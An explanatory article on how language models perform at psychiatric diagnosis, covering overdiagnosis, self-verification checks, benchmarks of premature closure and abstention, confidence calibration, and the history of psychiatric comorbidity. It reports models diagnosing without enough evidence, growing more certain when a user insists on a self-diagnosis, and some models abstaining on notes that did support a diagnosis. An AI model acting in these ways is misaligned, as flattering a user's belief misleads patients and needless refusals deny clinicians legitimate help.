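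Sarma and colleagues found that self-verification raised PPV, averaged over vignettes, from 53% to 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 76% to 78% for o3-pro. Self-verification and the use of a reasoning model each improved PPV significantly, but neither changed sensitivity significantly. Choosing o3-pro over GPT-4.1 raised PPV by 19 percentage points, while adding self-verification to GPT-4.1 raised it by seven. The gain from choosing o3-pro may not come from reasoning itself, because the two models differ in other ways too.

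### Patients who really have two disorders

Of the 106 vignettes, 43 had two or more reference diagnoses, and these accounted for 101 of the 163 diagnoses. A check that looks for diagnoses to remove puts these patients at the greatest risk of losing a correct one. The totals do not show how many of o3-pro's nine lost diagnoses came from this group. Some may have belonged to patients with a single disorder, for whom the model kept a wrong diagnosis and dropped the right one.

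The wording of the question adds to the risk. In the DSM, "better explained by" means that the symptoms belong to the other disorder, but in ordinary English it can also mean that the other disorder caused them. If a woman develops PTSD after an assault and then starts drinking heavily to sleep, the PTSD may well explain why she drinks, but alcohol use disorder is still a separate diagnosis and may need its own treatment. A model that takes the question in its everyday sense would remove that diagnosis. The instruction also ends with a request for a single diagnosis if one "is better than the other", which could lead the model to choose the more prominent of two disorders that are both present.

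A more serious problem is that the question, as Sarma and colleagues print it, names the two diagnoses but leaves out the case. They also state that each prompt was independent and included no earlier input. If the printed wording is the whole prompt, the model had to judge from the names alone whether this patient needed both diagnoses. The names are enough to tell that major depressive disorder usually makes adjustment disorder redundant, but not whether this woman's panic attacks began ten years before her depression. The check would then test which diagnoses tend to go together, and two patients with the same pair would tend to get the same answer. This would explain why the check removes so many of a weaker model's redundant diagnoses but does so poorly on the difficult pairs.

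An obvious improvement would be to include the case and ask whether each disorder accounts for symptoms that the other does not. A system could also keep both diagnoses and mark one as doubtful. A psychiatrist reviewing the list can catch a doubtful diagnosis more easily than a missing one, because they can see it and question it. Listing disorders that a person does not have may do more harm when that person is using a chatbot alone.

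### Did the models remember the cases?

The casebook could be in the models' training data, so Sarma and colleagues checked for memorisation. They gave each model the first three sentences of a vignette and asked it to reproduce the next two or three sentences exactly, or to write a plausible continuation if it did not recognise the text. They repeated this from the halfway point.

No model reproduced any sentence exactly, and two measures of overlap with the real text were low. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, averaged between 0.11 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words, averaged about 0.01.

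This is good evidence that the models could not recite the vignettes, but weaker evidence that they did not know the answers, because a model may have learned a case's diagnosis without being able to reproduce its text. A more direct check would be to give the model only the opening sentences and ask for the diagnosis. If it were right much more often than those sentences could justify, it would probably have seen the case before. Either way, memorised answers would make the models look less prone to overdiagnosis than they are, so contamination can't explain the extra diagnoses.

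### Where the extra diagnoses come from

The wording of the prompt may lead models to add diagnoses. Sarma's prompt specified a list, described the patient as having "one or more" diagnoses, and gave an example answer with two, insomnia disorder and bipolar I disorder. The models overdiagnosed even though the prompt also contained an instruction not to include "any incorrect, inappropriate, or candidate diagnoses". The researchers did not vary the wording, so its effect is conjecture. Running the same vignettes with a one-diagnosis example would be an easy way to test it.

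A second possibility is that models notice which disorders resemble the case but do not apply the exclusion rules. Sarma and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. When they asked models about pairs of diagnoses, Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew 41% of its wrong diagnoses, GPT-4.1 33%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 22% and o3-pro 17%. The models could evidently reject these diagnoses but had not done so when they wrote the list. *MENTALBENCH* supports this indirectly, since strong models did well on simple questions about DSM-5 but worse when disorders had overlapping symptoms.

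But most of the wrong diagnoses remained after the check, so failure to apply exclusion rules is at most part of the explanation. Some of these were probably misdiagnoses. A vignette with a single wrong diagnosis, for instance, was never checked because there was nothing to compare the diagnosis with. Others may have been correct diagnoses that the casebook's author left out.

Overdiagnosis is less likely to come from models reporting symptoms that aren't there. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026) compares ten models with 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated interviews, using a 100-item checklist. The clinicians tended to infer symptoms too readily, while the models more often marked an item as impossible to assess. Three interviews is a small sample, and the models had only transcripts while the clinicians saw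 recordings. But if the result holds more widely, overdiagnosis arises mainly in the step from symptoms to disorders.

Models may also give too many diagnoses because of the cases they have learned from. Case reports describe patients who are ill, so a model trained on them may diagnose a disorder in anyone described in clinical language. In Sarma's June study, only one of the 106 vignettes had no diagnosis in the reference, and all four models gave that case a diagnosis. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, since there was only one such case and the prompt had told the models that the patient had a diagnosis. The Polish study of life stories also included only one healthy person, whom most models seem to have recognised as healthy. A proper test would need many accounts of people who are unhappy or odd but not ill.

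### Rules in the prompt and rules in a program

Decision trees control the order of the questions. A looser approach is to tell the model which steps to take and let it work through them in one answer. In *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis*, Yuan, Tamo and colleagues (2025) had models extract the symptoms from a patient-clinician conversation, match them to three candidate disorders, check the criteria for each, check the exclusion rules, and then diagnose.

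These steps raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 79% to 88% on 1,339 conversations, compared with a direct instruction. Claude 3 Haiku improved only from 75% to 77%, while OpenBioLLM, a medical model, went from 31% to 76%. The direct instruction also included the DSM-5 criteria, so the gains came from the steps rather than from access to them, as in Wu's study.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence, though, because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, produced the reference diagnoses by applying the DSM-5 criteria to symptoms that experts had annotated. A model could therefore score well by making the same mistakes as GPT-4o-mini. Yuan and colleagues also ran a test with authoritative reference diagnoses, where the steps raised Claude 3 Haiku's score from 57% to 69% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 71% to 75%. Those cases were physical illnesses such as asthma and pneumonia, so these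 gains show that working in steps can help with diagnosis, but not that it reduces overdiagnosis in psychiatry.

At the other extreme, a system can leave the diagnosis to a conventional program. In one design, a language model translates the ICD-11 diagnostic manual into a logic program, which is a set of formal rules, and experts review and correct the rules. Separate software, called a solver, then applies the rules to the facts about a patient to work out which diagnoses follow. For a depressive episode, the rules would include the five-symptom threshold, the two-week minimum and the exclusions, each written as a condition that the patient either meets or does not.

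The solver would check every rule for every patient and always give the same answer for the same facts. If it reached an odd diagnosis, a psychiatrist could find the rule responsible and change it, which nobody can do with the internal workings of GPT-4o. The experts' review is essential because a mistranslated rule would cause the same error in every patient it applied to.

This approach suits the DSM better than ICD-11. The DSM gives counts and durations that translate easily into code. ICD-11 is deliberately more flexible, so a programmer must replace phrases that leave room for judgement with exact thresholds, and the resulting program may be stricter than the manual.

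### What rules cannot fix

Explicit rules depend on the facts they are given. Before a solver can count a patient's symptoms, a person or a language model must decide whether "I can't face breakfast" means loss of appetite. A decision tree leaves the same decisions to the model, one question at a time, and a single mistake can lead to the wrong diagnosis. If a model answers each of six questions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all six right only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

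Yes-or-no answers make this worse when the account is vague. In WiseMind, the model could also ask the patient for more detail, and when Wu and colleagues removed that option, accuracy fell to 56%, at least 24 percentage points below the complete system. A model that reads a written case can't ask, so it has to guess or decline to answer.

Some of the questions also require judgement, however carefully they are worded. Question 1 in the tree for depressed mood is whether a drug or medication caused the low mood. The teacher's symptoms began a few days after she started steroids, which suggests that the steroids caused them. But if her marriage had broken down the same week, one psychiatrist might blame the steroids and another the marriage. Both could then follow the tree correctly and reach different diagnoses.

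## Do models notice when a case lacks the information for a diagnosis?

Suppose the first note about the teacher lists her symptoms but doesn't mention her steroids or say whether she has ever had mania. Major depressive disorder is the most likely diagnosis, but two quick questions, about medication and past mania, could change it. The answers also affect treatment, because an antidepressant given alone can set off mania in some people with bipolar disorder. The right response to this note is to ask, and if nobody can answer, to leave the diagnosis open.

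Missing clinical information is common. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* cites a survey of 32 American primary care clinics in which 13.6% of consultations were missing clinical information, and a study in which nearly 48% of psychiatric emergency cases lacked a sufficient physical examination. Without that examination, it is hard to rule out a medical cause. Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on a diagnosis before having enough information.

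### Why ordinary tests miss premature closure

Most tests of diagnosis can't detect premature closure because every case has an answer. Suppose two models each know the answer to 70 of 100 cases. The first declines to answer the remaining 30 and scores 70%. The second guesses, gets 10 of the 30 right and scores 80%, so it ranks higher despite giving 20 wrong diagnoses.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from half of a set of medical exam questions and let models abstain if no option was appropriate. When the correct option was missing from questions in the style of the American licensing exam, the models still picked a wrong option between 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the time.

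Handler and colleagues also tested models on open-ended health questions. When a question needed more context but contained no obvious danger signs, the models gave inappropriately direct answers 73% to 96% of the time. When the question suggested an emergency, they did so 5% to 36% of the time. That is a bad sign for psychiatry, because a depressed patient's story doesn't sound more urgent when it leaves out whether they have had mania.

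### How Safe-Psych works

Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, built a psychiatric test, Safe-Psych, in which waiting is sometimes the correct answer. It uses 1,048 anonymised notes on adults admitted to one psychiatric hospital in Romania between 2010 and 2025, translated into English. The model reads each note in up to five parts:

1. The presenting symptoms
2. The psychiatric history, mostly whether the patient had been in a psychiatric hospital before
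3. The psychiatrist's examination
4. The psychologist's examination, usually with test scores
5. Other relevant diagnoses, such as epilepsy or a stroke

After each part of a case, the model can diagnose, ask for more information (clarify) or decline to diagnose (abstain). A diagnosis ends the case, but if the model asks for more information, it gets the next part, if there is one.

Two psychiatrists independently read each complete note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis. If so, they gave an ICD-10 code and marked the earliest part at which the evidence was sufficient. If not, they recorded what was missing. A senior psychiatrist settled disagreements about sufficiency or diagnosis. If the evidence becomes sufficient at part three, for example, the correct actions are to clarify after parts one and two and to diagnose from part three on. If the evidence never becomes sufficient,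 the correct action at the end is to abstain.

The psychiatrists did not use the hospital's diagnosis, because the treating doctors had met the patient and may have known things missing from the note. This avoids a problem in MentalSeek-Dx, where at least one reference diagnosis seemed to depend on unrecorded facts.

The two psychiatrists agreed on whether a note was sufficient 90.4% of the time, but kappa was only 0.59 because most notes were clearly sufficient. They agreed that 81% of the notes were sufficient and 9% were insufficient, and disagreed about the other 10%. When at least one of them thought a note was insufficient, the other agreed only about half the time. They agreed much better on when the evidence became sufficient (94.1%). For the notes that both found sufficient, their diagnoses had the same full ICD-10 code 79.9% of the time and fell in the same broad group, such as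 mood disorders, 89.5% of the time.

### How often the models diagnosed, asked and abstained

Presacan and colleagues first gave models the complete notes and told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient or fitted several diagnoses. Most models still gave a diagnosis for more than 60% of the notes that the psychiatrists had found insufficient. The table shows average results over five runs for four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two open models (Qwen-3-32B and Mistral-3.1-24B) and Med42, a small medical model. In the last column, a diagnosis is correct if it falls in the right ICD-10 category, such as F32 for a depressive episode.

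| Model | Insufficient notes it diagnosed anyway | Sufficient notes on which it abstained | Accuracy when it diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 14% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 69% | 21% | 48% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 24% | 58% | 54% |
| Med42 | 92% | 5% | 41% |

GPT-5.4 and Mistral are about equally poor at telling notes with enough information for a diagnosis from notes without it, although Mistral abstains more often. If a model abstained at random, its error rates in the first two columns would add up to 100%, however often it abstained. The sum is 85% for GPT-5.4 and 82% for Mistral, so both do only a little better than chance, and Med42 barely does so at 96%.

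Insufficient notes were also rare, which makes an abstention hard to interpret. At these rates, the psychiatrists would also have found the note insufficient in about one in six of GPT-5.4's abstentions and about one in nine of Mistral's. A psychiatrist would learn almost nothing about a note from Mistral's abstention.

When models received the notes in parts and were simply asked for a diagnosis, most of their diagnoses were premature. Presacan and colleagues looked at the cases where the psychiatrists would have wanted more information than the presenting symptoms. Given only those symptoms, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral asked for more information in over half of these cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42 in fewer than 10%.

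A second prompt told the models to diagnose only when they had sufficient evidence and otherwise to ask specific questions. Premature diagnoses fell substantially and more diagnoses came on time, but in many cases with enough evidence for a diagnosis, the models never gave one. Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely asked for more information under the first prompt. Under the second, with its largest reasoning budget, it abstained on 71% of the notes that contained enough information. Such a large shift probably means the model was responding more to the instruction than to gaps in the notes.

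Reasoning made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 24% of the insufficient notes with reasoning off, 19% with a small reasoning budget and 23% with a larger one. There were only about 95 insufficient notes, so the drop and the rise each amount to four or five patients.

Premature diagnoses were less accurate than on-time ones, whether the scoring used full codes, categories or broad groups. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of waiting, because the on-time group includes every case that can be diagnosed from the presenting symptoms alone, and those cases are probably easier. A better comparison is between the same notes given whole and in parts. Accuracy fell when the notes came in parts, even though a model could get the whole note by asking for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate model on complete notes, lost the most accuracy.

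### How much to trust the results

Some of Safe-Psych's limitations make the models look worse than they are. The neutral prompt instructed models to provide a diagnosis, so a model that gave one after the first part was doing as asked. The scoring also counted a "provisional" or "working" diagnosis as a commitment unless the model requested specific information. Psychiatrists routinely write provisional diagnoses on admission while they continue to investigate.

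The anonymised notes also lack information that the exclusion rules require. In the example that Presacan and colleagues print, the two-sentence history records only that the patient has a psychiatric history and that her symptoms began after she stopped treatment. If the notes on depressed patients are similar, many won't show whether the patient has ever been manic. A model that abstained for this reason would be applying the rules strictly, but Safe-Psych would count the abstention as unnecessary. Some of Mistral's 58% may be abstentions of this kind.

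Other design choices make the test easier than clinical practice. The psychiatrists read the whole note before marking the earliest part sufficient for a diagnosis, so hindsight probably made early evidence look more conclusive. To avoid unreliable records, the researchers excluded admissions whose admission and discharge diagnoses were inconsistent, but waiting would have helped patients whose diagnosis changed in hospital. The test also uses clinicians' notes, and in *MENTALBENCH* models did much worse on patients' own accounts than on professional summaries.

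The main statistical problem is the small number of insufficient notes. Presacan and colleagues give a confidence interval of 68% to 72% for how often GPT-5.4 diagnosed them, but this covers only the variation between runs on the same notes. With a different sample of 95 notes, the rate could easily be nine points higher or lower. Even the lower rate would be far too high, but the sample is too small to rank Qwen and GPT-5.4.

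The translation and the scoring probably matter less. A language model translated the notes, and they kept their meaning well when translated back into Romanian, according to an automatic check (0.889). GPT-5.4 sorted the answers into the three actions, although it was also one of the models under test. On 149 answers chosen to include difficult ones, it agreed with human raters nearly as well as they agreed with one another. All the notes and psychiatrists came from one hospital in Romania, and 77% of the patients were women, which is harder to discount.

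### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Prompts have sometimes done better in general medicine. When Handler and colleagues added an instruction to abstain when uncertain, the models' average rate of picking a wrong option fell from about 70% to 48%. Four of the five models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on answerable questions. Grok 3 improved the most on unanswerable questions but lost much more accuracy on answerable ones. Exam questions probably make abstaining easier, because a model that can work out the answer can check whether it is listed, while a psychiatric note has no list of options.

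*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that giving models an explicit option to abstain made them more cautious on medical questions, but that larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little.

Reasoning can make models more likely to give a diagnosis before they have enough information. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed models 1,050 published medical cases one observation at a time. Three AI models had marked the point at which the evidence singled out one of ten diagnoses, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-27B answered before that point in 37% of cases and was right in 73% of the cases it answered. With reasoning on, it answered too early in 94% of cases and was right in 37% of those it answered. The other six models tested both ways also answered too early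 more often with reasoning on.

Feng and colleagues then took the cases in which a model had answered too early and made it wait until the marked point. Accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. This is stronger evidence for waiting than Safe-Psych's comparison, because it compares early and later answers for the same patients. But the researchers had to supply the stopping point, which the models could not find themselves.

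Asking a question does not guarantee a better diagnosis either. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B synthetic medical cases with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or refer the case to a clinician, and they did not all make the same choice in 137 of 200 situations. Qwen asked for another fact in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence.

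Choosing which fact to see seems to have made Qwen more willing to diagnose, but not more accurate. It gave a diagnosis 68% of the time when it chose the fact, compared with 57% when it got a random one, a difference of borderline significance. Of those diagnoses, 65% were correct when it chose the fact and 67% when the fact was random.

The most encouraging result comes from psychiatry. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, had GPT-5.6 Terra read the transcripts of 101 AI-led interviews with volunteers in Iran. Two psychologists judged that 58 of the transcripts did not support a diagnosis. The model also withheld a diagnosis on 27 of these when prompted directly, and on 39 when it followed a structured procedure. With the structured procedure, it wrongly withheld a diagnosis on only one of the 43 transcripts that did support one.

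In that procedure the model first assesses whether it has enough information, then marks each piece of evidence as present, denied, unclear or unassessed, and weighs the alternatives before naming any diagnosis. The difference between "denied" and "unassessed" matters for the teacher, because a note that never mentions mania is easy to mistake for one in which she denied it. However, the psychologists also withheld a diagnosis when a volunteer didn't meet the criteria for one, so some of the improvement may come from recognising people who are not ill rather than from noticing missing information.

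Developers can also train a model to look for missing information. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, trained a small model to keep a list of criteria and exclusions it had not yet checked, and rewarded it for questions that shortened the list. In 400 simulated consultations based on Chinese hospital records, it chose correctly among depression, anxiety, a mixture of the two and other disorders 69% of the time, compared with 60% for the best alternative. Another program played the patients, so it is unclear whether the questions would work as well on people who are evasive or confused.

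### Confidence, the model's and the user's

A model could in principle report how sure it is and leave the decision to the clinician. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models are overconfident on average, and most overconfident on hard tasks. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was, if anything, underconfident on most cases, usually getting the answer right in every trial while reporting 75% to 85% confidence. But in a set of cases where signs of Alzheimer-type dementia competed with signs of depression, it was right in four of nine trials and still reported 73% confidence on average. Nine trials are very few, but a clinician would most want a warning in cases like these.

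A user's confidence in a self-diagnosis can make a chatbot more confident in it too. In *When conviction outpaces evidence*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 accounts of possible attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults and extended each in two ways over five messages. In one version, the user added clinically relevant facts, such as whether the trouble began in childhood or affected more than one part of life. In the other, the user reported a positive online screening test, identified with ADHD content online, grew surer of having ADHD and finally asked for confirmation.

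The researchers tested GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. By the fifth message, 38% of replies to the increasingly convinced users expressed more certainty than the facts supported, compared with 12% of replies to users who had added facts. At the fourth message, before anyone asked for confirmation, the figures were already 29% and 10%. The convinced users' messages were also longer and mentioned ADHD about six times rather than once, so repetition may explain part of the effect.

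Better confidence estimates alone would not be enough to stop models from diagnosing without enough information. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that a model may report low confidence and answer anyway if its training favoured responding. It recommends testing models on pairs of cases, one answerable and one with too little information, and measuring both their confidence and what they do. In psychiatry, a researcher could delete the sentence ruling out past mania from a depressed patient's note and see whether the model asks about past mania instead of diagnosing. Safe-Psych withholds whole sections of a note, so it can't show whether a model would notice that a single sentence is missing.

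## Why do psychiatric diagnoses so often come in twos and threes?

Even a complete account of a patient can leave open how many disorders to diagnose. For example, suppose a passenger attacked a bus driver eight months ago. Since then the driver has had vivid, unwanted memories of the attack, avoided buses, startled at small noises and felt cut off from his family. He worries most days about money, his father's health and his daughter's exams, and cannot stop. He has low mood, has lost interest in football, sleeps badly, is always tired and cannot concentrate. He has been off work for months.

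His symptoms meet the DSM-5-TR criteria for PTSD, generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder. It is much less clear whether he has three disorders or one that the manual describes in three ways.

### A definition made for physical disease

Alvan Feinstein, an American doctor, introduced the term comorbidity in 1970. He defined it as "any distinct additional clinical entity" that a patient has before or during the course of the disease under study. One of his examples was a patient with lung cancer who also has coronary artery disease. These are clearly two illnesses rather than two descriptions of one, because doctors can find the tumour in the lung and the narrowing in the arteries of the heart.

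Nordgaard, Nielsen and colleagues (2023), in *Psychiatric comorbidity*, argue that Feinstein's idea depends on each disease having a known cause or a well-defined pathology, and most mental disorders have neither. Distinctive symptoms could separate disorders instead, but many symptoms, such as anxiety, occur in many disorders. DSM-5-TR also warns against assuming that its categories have absolute boundaries.

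Psychiatrists adopted the term "comorbidity" in the 1980s. The word "comorbid" does not appear in the DSM-III of 1980, but it appears more than 600 times in the DSM-5 of 2013. In 2005 the psychiatrist Michael First argued that true comorbidity in Feinstein's sense is rare in psychiatry, and that most of what psychiatrists call comorbidity is an artefact of dividing illness into many narrow categories. He still favoured recording several diagnoses. Nordgaard and colleagues object that this uses the word without its original meaning.

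### How common it is

Interviewers for the US National Comorbidity Survey Replication questioned 9,282 adults between 2001 and 2003. About 26% had a mental disorder in the previous year, and 45% of those had two or more. Chance explains little of this overlap. About a third of respondents aged 18 to 44 had any disorder, so if disorders occurred independently, at most a third of those with generalised anxiety disorder would have had another. But 85% did, as did 76% of those with a major depressive episode and 75% of those with PTSD.

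People with more diagnoses were also more likely to be seriously ill. The researchers classed 10% of people with one disorder as serious cases, 26% of those with two and 50% of those with three or more. *Prevalence, persistence, and severity of 12-month and 30-day DSM-5 disorders* reports a similar rise in Hong Kong, from 19% to 39% to 50%.

The American interviewers were not clinicians, and the researchers set aside the exclusion rules when they counted comorbidity, but clinicians' own diagnoses show the same pattern. *Exploring Comorbidity Within Mental Disorders Among a Danish National Population* (Plana-Ripoll, Pedersen and colleagues, 2019) used the psychiatric hospital records of 5.9 million people. It sorted diagnoses into ten groups and found that a diagnosis in any group raised the risk of a later diagnosis in every other group. Among people diagnosed with a mood disorder before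 the age of 20, 38% of women and 31% of men were diagnosed within five years with a disorder from the group that includes anxiety disorders and PTSD.

The timing of second diagnoses helps to separate diagnostic uncertainty from lasting risk. In the first six months after a mood disorder diagnosis, people received new diagnoses from the anxiety group at 78 times the rate of people without a mood disorder. After 15 years, the rate was still about four times as high. Much of the early spike probably comes from doctors completing or revising their first assessment, and patients already in psychiatric care also have more chances to receive a second diagnosis. Neither explains well why the rate is still higher after 15 years.

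### Causes that run between disorders, or behind them

One disorder may bring on another. The driver's memories of the attack may keep him awake and at home, and months of that could make him depressed. If so, all three diagnoses can be correct, just as alcohol use disorder is a separate diagnosis in someone who drinks because of PTSD. Treating the PTSD early might then have prevented the depression.

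Alternatively, the disorders may share causes. The attack could have set off all three separately, perhaps in someone whose genes or childhood had already made him vulnerable. Three diagnoses would again be correct, but there would be less reason to expect the depression to lift once the PTSD did.

The Danish records fit shared causes somewhat better. If depression caused anxiety but not the reverse, depression should raise the risk of later anxiety more than anxiety raises the risk of later depression, yet the two increases were nearly the same. Plana-Ripoll and colleagues take this as support for shared risk, though the result would be the same if each disorder caused the other.

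Family studies offer another test. In *Anxiety disorders and depression*, Leckman, Merikangas and colleagues compared relatives of people who had depression and an anxiety disorder with relatives of people who had depression alone. The first group had higher rates of both depression and anxiety disorders. If anxiety were merely a feature of depression, there would be little reason for these relatives to have more anxiety disorders, so the finding supports diagnosing the driver's anxiety separately. It is not conclusive, because depression with anxiety could be a more severe, more heritable form of one illness.

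### The same symptom counted three times

Some comorbidity comes from the criteria themselves. The table shows which of the driver's symptoms count towards each diagnosis.

| Symptom | PTSD | Generalised anxiety disorder | Major depressive disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted memories of the attack | Yes | | |
| Avoiding buses | Yes | | |
| Startling easily | Yes | | |
| Feeling cut off from his family | Yes | | |
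| Worry he cannot control | | Yes | |
| Low mood | | | Yes |
| Loss of interest | Yes | | Yes |
| Poor sleep | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poor concentration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tiredness | | Yes | Yes |

His ten symptoms count 16 times across the three diagnoses. Generalised anxiety disorder requires at least three symptoms besides the worry, and all three of his also count towards depression. If he slept well, he would be one symptom short for both depression and generalised anxiety disorder, and would meet the criteria only for PTSD.

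Counting each symptom only once would leave the driver with a single diagnosis, as this explanation predicts, but which one would depend on where the clinician began. If a clinician began with PTSD and assigned it every symptom that fits, too few would be left for depression or generalised anxiety. A clinician who began with depression would diagnose only depression, because PTSD requires two symptoms from each of two groups and only one would remain in each. Beginning with generalised anxiety would also leave only that diagnosis.

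But overlapping symptoms can't explain all comorbidity. A specific phobia, such as a fear of dogs, shares no defining symptoms with depression, yet the two were clearly correlated in the American survey (0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

### The rules that used to remove the extra diagnoses

For much of the twentieth century psychiatrists tried to give each patient one diagnosis. Desai (2006), in *Comorbidity in psychiatry*, explains that they did so partly for a practical reason, because one diagnosis led to one plan of treatment, which doctors expected to relieve all the symptoms. They ranked disorders in a hierarchy, with those caused by brain disease or other physical illness at the top, followed by schizophrenia, mood disorders, anxiety disorders and personality disorders. Under this system a disorder could produce the symptoms of any disorder below it, so a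 patient with schizophrenia who was also anxious was diagnosed only with schizophrenia.

DSM-III turned much of this hierarchy into explicit exclusion rules. *The conceptual evolution of exclusion rules in the DSM* (Cooper, 2026) traces the later history of these rules. In 1984, Jeffrey Boyd and colleagues tested the hierarchy with data from a large American community study. As the theory predicted, having a disorder raised the odds of having those below it in the hierarchy, but it also raised the odds of having every other disorder, including those above it. The 1987 revision dropped many of the rules, and later editions dropped more.

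Under DSM-IV, the driver would have had two disorders, because a clinician could not diagnose generalised anxiety that occurred only alongside a mood disorder. DSM-5 removed that rule in 2013, and Cooper cites an estimate that this raised the number of people who had ever had generalised anxiety disorder by 37%. The driver would now have three disorders, unless the clinician decides that PTSD better explains his worrying. That is hard to argue for his worry about his daughter's exams, but would be easier to argue for a worry that she will be attacked on her way home.

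Some psychiatrists want to restore the diagnostic hierarchy. Nordgaard and colleagues argue that clinicians now divide one patient's symptoms among separate disorders, such as schizophrenia and OCD, and miss how the symptoms fit together. They also point out that the Danish study did not apply ICD-10's hierarchical rules, so its finding of widespread comorbidity may partly reflect poor differential diagnosis.

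This is a reasonable warning against treating every recorded diagnosis as a separate disease. But a study that applied the exclusion rules first could not test them, because the rules would have removed the combinations in question. There is also little evidence for the hierarchy. Slade and Andrews (2002), in *Exclusion criteria in the diagnostic classifications of DSM-IV and ICD-10*, noted that little research had shown it to be meaningful.

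A strict hierarchy would also work badly for the driver. Depression ranks above the anxiety disorders, which traditionally included PTSD, so he would be diagnosed only with depression, and his diagnosis would not reflect the attack. Nordgaard and colleagues would withhold a second diagnosis only when the first can account for the symptoms. Depression does not account for his memories of the attack, so their version would probably give him both depression and PTSD.

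They also propose separating lasting conditions, such as personality disorders, from episodes, such as a bout of depression. A new episode on top of a lasting condition would justify a second diagnosis. That would help if the driver had been a constant worrier since his twenties, but it doesn't help much when all the symptoms began in the same month.

Cooper is less hopeful that better rules will solve the problem, because the existing rules serve different purposes. Some reflect a belief that two diagnoses describe one illness, others exist because one disorder is hard to recognise in the presence of another, and others are there for convenience. Someone with borderline personality disorder who misuses drugs can receive two diagnoses, probably because the drug use may need its own treatment. But someone with schizophrenia and mild depressive symptoms usually receives only one, even though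 the depression may also need its own treatment.

### Networks and dimensions

Two newer approaches reject the question of how many diagnoses a patient has. In 2010 Angélique Cramer and colleagues proposed that a disorder is a network of symptoms that cause one another, with no underlying disease behind them. The driver sleeps badly, which makes him tired, so he cannot concentrate, and he makes mistakes and worries about them. Symptoms that belong to two disorders act as bridges between them. On this theory his three diagnoses are convenient names for parts of one network, and a useful answer would identify the symptoms that keep the rest going, perhaps his bad sleep.

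The theory can be tested by checking whether relieving a bridge symptom also relieves symptoms of the two disorders it connects. But researchers have often built these networks from surveys that questioned each person once, which can show that poor sleep and worry occur together but not which came first.

The other approach replaces categories with dimensions, which are measured on a scale, like blood pressure. In 2014 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues analysed data from a study that has followed about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand. They found that one general dimension, which they called the p factor, accounted for much of the overlap among disorders. On this view, the driver would have a high p score, and his three diagnoses would mostly be a crude measure of it.

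The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) keeps more detail by arranging narrow dimensions under broader ones. It places depression, generalised anxiety and PTSD together under distress. The driver would have a high distress score and separate scores for worry, low mood and trauma symptoms, so a clinician would not have to decide whether he has one disorder or three.

A general dimension, or p factor, fits the finding that severity rises with each added diagnosis. But statistical analysis will tend to produce a p factor whenever nearly all disorders are positively correlated, and 98% of the correlations in the American survey were positive. Symptoms that cause one another would also produce that pattern, so finding a p factor does not show that the disorders share a single cause. The American researchers also found that correlations between pairs of disorders did not fully account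 for which combinations people had, which is hard to explain with only a few dimensions.

### The next DSM

The American Psychiatric Association is moving partway towards dimensions. In January 2026 it published five papers on the future of the DSM. One proposes an assessment in four parts: the patient's circumstances and functioning, biological factors, diagnoses, and "transdiagnostic features", or symptoms that occur across many disorders (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026).

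*Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* describes how this would work for a patient with three diagnoses. The clinician would record all three, rate the severity of each, and record anxiety separately as a transdiagnostic feature. The driver would presumably keep his three diagnoses. The proposal would describe him better than the current manual does, but it would not settle whether he has one illness or several.

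The new manual will be an online document that the association can update more easily. WBHM (2026) reported in January that there was no strict timeline for it. By May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) described the work as under way and gave the next edition's new name, the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual. DSM-5-TR applies until the new edition appears.

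### What the number changes

The number of diagnoses may matter little for the driver's medication, because the same class of antidepressants is a standard treatment for all three disorders. It matters more for psychotherapy. Therapy that works through memories of the attack is a treatment for PTSD, and a clinician who records only depression may never offer it.

Unnecessary diagnoses can also do harm. Nordgaard and colleagues describe a man with schizophrenia whose doctors added a diagnosis of ADHD because he was restless and could not concentrate, both of which are common in schizophrenia. An ADHD diagnosis can lead to treatment with stimulants, which some studies have linked to worsening psychosis. A doctor who treated the driver's anxiety as a separate problem might add a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that guidelines advise against in PTSD. But people with several diagnoses tend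 to be more seriously ill, so removing diagnoses can hide how much help someone needs unless the clinician records severity another way.

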